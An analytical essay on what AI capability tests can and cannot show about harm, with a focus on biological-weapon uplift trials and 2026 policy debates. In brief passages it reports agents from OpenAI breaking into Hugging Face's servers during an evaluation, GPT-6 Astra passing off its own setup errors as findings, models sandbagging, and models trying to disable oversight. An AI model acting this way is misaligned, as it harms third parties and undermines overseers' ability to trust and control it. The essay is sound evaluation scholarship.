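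## What a capability test can and cannot show about harm

A policy claim can cite a real, well-run test and still go further than the test allows. Researchers who study exams and psychological tests have long debated validity, and they treat it as a property of the conclusion, though people often question the benchmark itself. A written driving test may be good evidence that a candidate knows the road signs but poor evidence that she can park. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this view to AI, where the same score can strongly support one conclusion and barely support another.

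### Three claims from one science test

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A claim about arithmetic is easy to match to a test, because a test can measure arithmetic accuracy directly. Claims about intelligence are much harder, since we can measure intelligence only through tasks that are supposed to reflect it.

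To judge the match, they suggest checking five kinds of validity:

- **Content:** do the questions cover everything the claim covers?
- **Criterion:** do the scores agree with an established measure of the same thing?
- **Construct:** does the test measure the ability it names, or something else, such as skill at taking tests?
- **External:** would the result hold in other settings?
- **Consequential:** what happens when people act on the score, and does anyone lose out unfairly?

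Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. The narrowest claim to draw from a model's high score is that it can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find that GPQA mostly supports this claim, because experts selected the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level tests.

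A second claim is that the model can answer such questions across specialised sciences in general. Testing this would require questions from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and some that require a written answer. The broadest claim, that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, is largely unsupported. Supporting it would require testing other kinds of reasoning, comparing the scores with other reasoning tests and showing that the ability extends beyond science, for example to logic puzzles. The paper calls its ratings subjective, but their order seems right.

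Even the narrowest claim depends on how testers ran the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reran the Diamond subset of the GPQA questions on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developer had reported a score of 65%, but Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings.

### From a score to a harm

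All three GPQA claims are about ability. A claim that a model is dangerous needs further steps, each with its own evidence.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| From score to ability | The model would do as well on new tasks of the kind the claim names | Fresh questions, other formats, checks that the model did not see the answers in training |
| From ability to use | A real person can get the help out of the model, notice its mistakes and carry out its advice | Trials in which people work with and without the model |
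| From use to harm | Somebody tries, obtains whatever else the plan requires and gets past the defences | Incident records, data on attacks, risk models |

A capability evaluation provides evidence only for the first step. Carro and colleagues exclude from their definition any study that measures a system's effects on people in real use, because such a study treats the AI's help as an intervention and must measure the difference that help makes.

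Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show that a claim about what an AI system measures can be wrong even when its scores are accurate. In one of their examples, an employer uses a system that correctly predicts how long people stay in a job, and rejects an applicant with a low forecast for lacking diligence. But people also leave because of poor working conditions or better offers, so the system never measured diligence. They contrast this with software that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. That inference is sound because doctors have defined the disease, its signs are visible in the photograph, and the claim is only that the software detects it.

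Tests for dangerous abilities differ in how closely they resemble the harm itself. Breaking into a practice server is close to the harmful act, although a real target may have better defences. Answering virology questions is further from making a weapon, so a claim about weapons risk needs more support from other evidence.

### Two sound findings that do not join

Policy arguments often rely on a different study for each step. Reynolds shows how such an argument can fail even if every study is sound. In his example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when testers supply the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a product that searches a legal database. Together, these results don't establish that the product's memos will be reliable once a lawyer has reviewed them.

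Suppose the product's search misses a controlling case, which the memo must take into account, on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission. A fifth of the reviewed memos would then be seriously defective, but both findings would still be true, because the first study did not test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

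Findings can also fail to join when they concern exactly the same drafts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems each draft 100 memos:

| | System A, higher benchmark score | System B, lower benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10, mostly missing cases | 50, all with invented citations |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 4 | 50 |
| Defective memos after review | 6 | 0 |
| Prediction from the average catch rate | 1 | 5 |

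Reviewers catch 54 of the 60 defects, or 90%, and the six they miss are all in A's memos. An analyst who applies the 90% average to both systems would wrongly expect A to be five times safer than B.

In Reynolds's notation, B is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The correct prediction is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The analyst has used P(Z | D), the average result of review, in place of P(Z | D, B), the result for systems with that benchmark score. The shortcut is safe if the benchmark score reveals nothing more about whether reviewers will catch a defect, once the analyst knows what state the draft is in. Here it fails because the better system makes mistakes that are harder to see.

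An argument about cyberattacks can have the same gap. One study might show that a model finds many flaws in practice programs, and another that most break-ins exploit a software flaw. Together they do not show that the model will cause more break-ins, because defenders may find the same flaws and repair them quickly. Alternatively, the model may find the few flaws that matter most, in which case its average score would understate the danger.

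A law firm can check a sample of its own reviewed memos instead of relying on the whole chain of inference. Reynolds sketches such a study with made-up results, in which the product meets the firm's standard for one type of legal question and fails it for another, so the firm can approve only the first use. A government worried about an engineered epidemic cannot sample the outcome, so it has to rely on the chain, and somebody has to check that each step follows from the last.

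### When a test understates ability

Test results may give only a lower bound on a model's ability, as OpenAI warned about o3, and changing the settings can raise a score a great deal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 44.7% with it set high.

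The effect of reasoning effort on test scores varies by task, so testers cannot correct for it by a fixed amount. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on visual tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

A score may also depend on which users the testers have in mind. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published result on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might change the figure back, because the higher score came from a level of reasoning it did not sell. The lower figure is the better guide to what a customer could do, while the higher one is more relevant to what OpenAI's own staff or a thief who stole the model could do.

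A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if nothing has inflated it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, lists problems that include developers gaming their results and test questions leaking into training data. A model that has memorised the answers will score above its real ability. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason. The review also covers the opposite problem, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

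### When a test overstates usefulness

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on it. Epoch also gave both models the kind of work its own staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in the comparison met the employee standard on any task.

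The gap is best treated as a rough estimate. An earlier round in October used only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round was similarly small, swapping a few tasks could have changed the gap considerably. The gap is still good evidence that two models with the same index score can differ in usefulness.

A single index number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. The earlier GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 points to 164, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. For a claim about hacking, the software score would probably be more relevant than the overall lead.

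Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, while real work includes deciding what to do and noticing mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their text limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. METR found a similar weakness in the tests behind its time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. METR's additional experiments found little evidence that progress was slower on somewhat more realistic work, but they could not rule out slower progress across the full range of a software engineer's job.

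These results give some reassurance about long, complicated plots, in which someone has to notice when a step has gone wrong, but less about simple crimes. Epoch rejects a cluttered chart that an employee would be expected to redo, but an ugly fraudulent email may still fool its reader. Hong and colleagues also point out that flawed output can help someone who can find and fix the mistakes. An expert criminal may therefore get more from a 65% solution than a novice does.

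### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measure how often it succeeds on every one of several tries. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, for a single-try score of 83%. Any four of those runs include at least one success, so its score for succeeding at least once in four tries is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the failure, so its score for succeeding on all four tries is 33%.

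On the full test, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, they averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%), but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

These failure rates are higher than a user would see in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were designing the test. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and they did not have to answer each one four times.

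The measure a policymaker needs depends on the harm. An attacker looking for a way into a computer system can often try again after a failure and may need to succeed only once, so the chance of at least one success matters most. A novice following a long laboratory procedure may need every instruction to be right and may be unable to tell which one was wrong. If a model gave correct advice 97.8% of the time, and its errors were independent, all 20 steps of a procedure would be right only 64% of the time. A single-try score can therefore understate how much a model could help the attacker and overstate how much it could help the novice.

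### Fifty clean trials

Suppose testers try 50 times to get a dangerous result from a model and never succeed. If the true chance of a dangerous result is p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that all 50 are clean is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean test is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

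The test is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 dangerous results per 100 attempts. Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates this upper limit, which falls to about 1.5% with 200 clean trials. Testers need about 3,000 clean trials to lower it to one in a thousand, and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million.

Real trials are seldom independent, which weakens the limit further. Testers often run the same prompt several times, and a model tends to succeed or fail on a given prompt consistently. In the results from *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a 91.2% success rate and got all 16 answers in a group right 63.0% of the time. If the 91.2% rate had applied independently to every run, it would have got all 16 right only about 23% of the time. The actual figure was higher because the failures were concentrated on certain questions.

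Suppose the 50 clean trials were ten runs of each of five prompts, and every run of a prompt would have given the same result. The testers then have only five independent observations, and the upper limit is 45%.

Small changes in wording also affect test results. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three variants produced 11 failures in 324 runs. Testers who used only those three would have concluded that the models rarely failed, and testers could miss a dangerous answer just as easily.

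Trials can share other weaknesses, such as the same model version, scoring method or setup mistake. If testers accidentally gave a model too little room to answer, as GPT-6 Astra did in its experiment, and counted every missing answer as harmless, the model would look safe in all of those runs.

The calculation also assumes that the testers' prompts resemble the ones the model will later receive. A criminal keeps trying prompts until one works and may then share it with others, so even 3,000 trials with ordinary prompts and no failures would be weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

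### Why test at all

Tests have advantages over the other kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat them, as Epoch did with GPQA, and may get a different result. A legislator can ask an expert to explain a judgement but cannot rerun it. Outsiders can also examine the tests themselves for flaws. In October 2026 Epoch published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to decide on the other four.

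Tests also allow comparisons over time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional did. When the test appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the early rise may have come from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. People can agree that scores have risen substantially even if they disagree about what 41.3% means for jobs.

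An average score can hide changes on individual tasks. Reynolds describes a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points, some up and some down. A regulator who compares two versions of a model by their average scores could miss an improvement in a dangerous skill if harmless skills got worse.

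The most important advantage of capability tests is that they can be run before anyone uses a model, whereas an incident record begins after something has gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act already relies on this by using benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that tests poorly matched to the claims they are used to support could give regulators false confidence in unsafe systems or lead them to restrict safe ones. They propose that developers state which claims their tests are meant to support, and why they do so, before an AI system enters a critical field such as healthcare.

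A test can be useful even if it covers only one step towards a harm. If a plan requires a certain skill, and a model lacks it even when testers give it good tools and plenty of time, the model probably cannot carry out the plan. That can justify releasing the model without special safeguards, but testers have to repeat the test when a stronger model or better tools appear.

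## Claims about biological weapons compared with the trials

Researchers have tested how useful AI is for making biological weapons for longer than they have tested most other dangers that legislators cite. They began with planning exercises and knowledge tests and have since tested novices in a working laboratory, so claims made to policymakers can be compared with several kinds of results.

### The Senate warning of July 2023

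Dario Amodei testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that AI systems at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all of them without safeguards.

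He cited a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts, but described its findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered senators private briefings and said that the officials already briefed found the results "disquieting". The testimony gives no scores or number of participants and mentions no control group.

The other evidence was the growth in the resources used to build models. By Amodei's figures, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, these multiply to growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. But the figures measure what goes into a model, and nobody had shown how much that growth increases a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Amodei did tell the senators that the science of testing AI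 was "in its infancy", and he asked Congress to fund it.

Amodei's caveats soon disappeared from accounts of his estimate. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported concern in both parties. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave his estimate as "in as little as two years", omitting the longer end of his range. Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), said at the hearing that several witnesses had "put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers and that it "may be shorter". Blumenthal applied the timeline to the dangers themselves, whereas Amodei had estimated when AI might supply missing knowledge if nobody added safeguards.

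### Two studies of the models of 2023

The first trials with control groups appeared in January 2024. People still cite them, although developers have long since replaced the models tested.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, reports a trial in which 12 teams of three people played attackers in four invented scenarios. Four teams had only the internet. The other eight also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9.

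Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to carry out.

The individual scores give a rough 95% interval for the effect of having a model, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. That interval is wide, and scores differed between teams by even more. One of three extra teams was skilled at getting round models' safeguards and received the highest score of all 15 teams. However, its success in biology came mainly from reading published papers, and the experts did not formally discuss its score, a step that had lowered the other teams' scores. One of the two models refused many questions, so the study partly measured refusals.

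The study's finding of "no statistically significant difference" is accurate, but 12 plans are too few to support its further suggestion that language models "do not substantially increase the risks" of attack planning. Mouton and colleagues also advised monitoring future models, and that part of their conclusion has held up best.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. All the participants answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

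The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its refusals. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that experts gain more from AI.

OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this result depended on a correction for making many comparisons. A researcher who makes 50 comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect two or three to look significant by chance, and the standard correction would lower the threshold for each comparison to 0.1%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

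OpenAI questioned whether the usual statistical methods suit this kind of test. They mainly guard against reporting an effect that isn't there, which makes sense for a new drug. When a test is meant to give early warning of a danger, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" was a little too confident, because OpenAI said the study could detect only very large effects. The summary's next sentence described the finding better by calling it inconclusive.

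### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Many of the questions include pictures, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. To get a question right, a person or model must select every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even on questions in their own specialities and with access to the internet.

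*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test's best-known result, that the leading model beat 94% of the expert virologists. The result is striking, but it measures knowledge rather than uplift.

The test also quickly stopped being informative, and beating expert virologists no longer distinguishes a new model from most of its competitors. Anthropic's models went from below the expert average to well above it within a year, and by May 2025 the company considered the test saturated because even its previous model had passed the human baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives Beam a score of 52% on the questions without pictures, against 21.1% for experts. That score tied for third among 13 models.

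### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, including filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers and more than 100 measures to prevent theft of the model. One reason for the safeguards was a trial, described in Anthropic's system card, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

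The control group averaged 25% (±13 points). Participants with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13 points), 2.53 times the control group's average. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%. All participants made critical failures, meaning mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out significant additional risk. That judgment was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 2.9 times, above the threshold.

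No model could have reached the upper mark of 5 times in this trial, however dangerous it was, because a perfect plan scores 100%, which is only four times the control group's 25%. The highest possible ratio also falls as the control group's score rises. If people using only the internet had scored 40%, no model could have exceeded even the lower mark.

Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one set of multi-step virology tasks, above the level that Anthropic treats as a warning, and 0.72 on another, in the range where more evaluation is needed. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 that would have concerned Anthropic, although the company did not think the grading was reliable.

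Anthropic made the most carefully worded of the prominent claims about AI and biology when it announced the safeguards, writing that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's abilities required them. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was less careful. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that he said Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models in the trials. He also told the magazine that someone could try to make a pandemic virus, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". His comparison with search and earlier models fits the scores, but his claim about a pandemic virus goes well beyond the results of a planning exercise in which nobody produced a workable plan.

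Within weeks, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like these measure the danger at all. Anthropic had run a trial with people, but the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed none for six other developers. One of the six was OpenAI, whose 2024 study concerned a model that was two years old by the time of that report.

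### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two larger studies of novices appeared in February 2026 and seemed to contradict each other.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading models. Zhang and colleagues reported that people with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of roughly 3.5. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the 4.16 as if it were the ratio of accuracies.

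On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, slightly above the experts' 22.2%. This is much better evidence of uplift than a model's own score. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", the skill people gain by doing laboratory work. Their data don't establish this, because nobody in the study did laboratory work. They write in the abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting round safeguards, but in the body of the paper they write that those participants gave "no indication of difficulty", which could mean only that they didn't mention it.

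The only experiments on laboratory work had been small. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot the company ran in 2024, in which eight people followed basic procedures. Claude made no detectable difference, and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic then helped to fund a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

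*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with only the internet or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

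Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). On the task where models seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further on average through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

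### What the laboratory trial can rule out

This trial leaves open whether AI helps novices in the lab, so a headline saying that it does not would misreport the result. The group with models had four successes and the internet group had five, so two more successes with models would have reversed the order. The 95% interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

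The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot with eight people provides even weaker evidence.

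Although the result was null, the upper end of the interval is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. If they could, far more than 4 people in 77 would have finished, especially since the trial provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | What people did | Without a model | With a model |
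|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Wrote an attack plan | 3.52 out of 9 | 3.30 out of 9 |
| Anthropic | Wrote an acquisition plan | 25% | 63% with Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved biology problems on a computer | About 5% | Just over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Newer models probably explain much of the difference between the two planning studies, though Anthropic also removed its model's safeguards. Newer models cannot explain the contrast among the last three rows, because participants in all three studies had access to Opus 4.

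One cause is that a grader gives a plan credit for each good part, so a plan can score 63% even with a mistake that would make the procedure fail in the laboratory. The main measure in the laboratory trial was stricter still, because people had to succeed at three tasks.

Knowledge tests also differ from trials in who asks the questions. Experts write the test questions and include the details that matter, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

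In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to test a common view that the laboratory result proved that lack of hands-on skill protects society. They looked at one task that began with choosing components, which requires only a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 participants with access to models as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, so hands-on work appeared to be the obstacle.

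But many of the 56 people had requested several components, including wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right components and the right method in their final attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, compared with 21% (12 of 56) by the original count. The models had often given bad advice on a question they were expected to answer well. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes.

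This is the most informative follow-up to the trial, and it considerably weakens the reassuring interpretation. It does not prove that newer models would help novices succeed, since people with good advice can still ruin an experiment. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by colleagues at SecureBio, had argued a week earlier that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. Automation may weaken that defence further. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks. One task was to write instructions for a laboratory robot, and in three experiments a robot successfully carried out instructions written by an OpenAI model.

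Whether a trial finds uplift also depends on how it defines uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large planning study that Amazon ran before a model's release. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and its participants had limited training. The researchers counted an uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. The biological result may differ from Anthropic's because the model was different or because the standard was, and it is not possible to tell which from the two trials.

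### Results that arrive after the model has gone

The laboratory trial was out of date before it ended. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial and Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the researchers added both. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. The reanalysis that changed the interpretation came out that November, when the relevant models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

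Faster studies are less realistic. Anthropic could run its planning trial before a release because the trial needed only small groups for two days, but it tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Laboratory trials take longer, so anyone who insists on one before adding safeguards will always be relying on results from a previous generation of models.

Rodriguez and colleagues' method offers a partial solution. Researchers can put the questions that participants asked to each new model and check whether the advice has improved, which takes far less time than another eight-week trial. This shows whether a known obstacle has gone, but governments would still need new laboratory trials from time to time to see how people behave with better advice. They would also need to decide which safeguards apply during a trial.

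In June 2025, OpenAI warned that successors to o3 would reach its High threshold for biology, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism quotes the company as saying it would not be acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological threat occurred. A month later, OpenAI applied the safeguards for that threshold to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. OpenAI both made the forecast and decided when the threshold applied, so the forecast's apparent success is little evidence of whether novices had become more dangerous.

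### Claims that went too far, and one still open

Andrew Gounardes's office campaigned for the RAISE Act in June 2025 under a headline about preventing "AI-Generated Bioweapons". No trial had tested whether AI could generate a weapon. In the published studies, people used a model to answer questions or write plans, and the laboratory trial was just beginning.

Opponents of early regulation had more support from the evidence in 2024, when the RAND and OpenAI studies had found no significant effect. Zoe Lofgren could fairly say then that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty risk. But both studies were too small to rule out a worrying effect, so it was a mistake to conclude from them that AI was safe, just as it is a mistake to conclude that from the laboratory trial now. Repeating Lofgren's statement today would mean ignoring Anthropic's planning trial and Zhang and colleagues'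 results.

Some officials' claims match the evidence. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The word "could" is about right, given the mixed test results from the UK AI Security Institute. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the institute's testers saw better answers to biology questions but found that models still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

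Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. He gave a range of two to three years, which ended between July 2025 and July 2026, and the laboratory trial took place at the start of that period. The models had not filled in all the missing pieces by then, at least for novices, because they still gave wrong advice on a step that needed only a computer. By the end of the period, models no longer made some of those errors. The absence of an attack does not refute the forecast either, because he was warning about what would happen without safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI had added them. A laboratory trial of the 2026 models with their safeguards removed would be a much fairer test.

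## Forecasts, insiders' warnings and incidents as evidence

The burst of activity on AI in the US Congress in the second half of 2026 was a response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents and to warnings from people who build AI, rather than to any test of a dangerous ability. Lawmakers can learn things from such evidence that they cannot learn from a test, since a break-in happens to a real company and an insider may have used models that nobody outside has seen. But outsiders cannot check a break-in or an insider's opinion by repeating it, as they can a test.

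### What moved Congress in 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in to its servers. The company did not yet know whose model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own. It had been testing the models on a benchmark of hacking ability, and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the break-in, the hacking abilities that had led the Commerce Department to restrict two Anthropic models, and a poll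 in which 86% of voters supported the idea. The sponsors named no capability evaluation. One supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, mentioned "controlled testing" in which models tried to disable their own oversight, but did not say which tests he meant.

The break-in cannot have inspired the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. The sponsors later cited the break-in to support the bill, but it only partly supports their rule. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and it began to do so on 19 July, when an alert revealed what they were doing, eight days after they had first got into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's system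 for monitoring its models' written reasoning did not cover this evaluation. The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The episode is therefore better evidence for compulsory monitoring than for an off switch.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called these warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said members of Congress should know about them. NDTV quotes Hubinger as saying "the risk from present models is low". He worried about superintelligence arising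 from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

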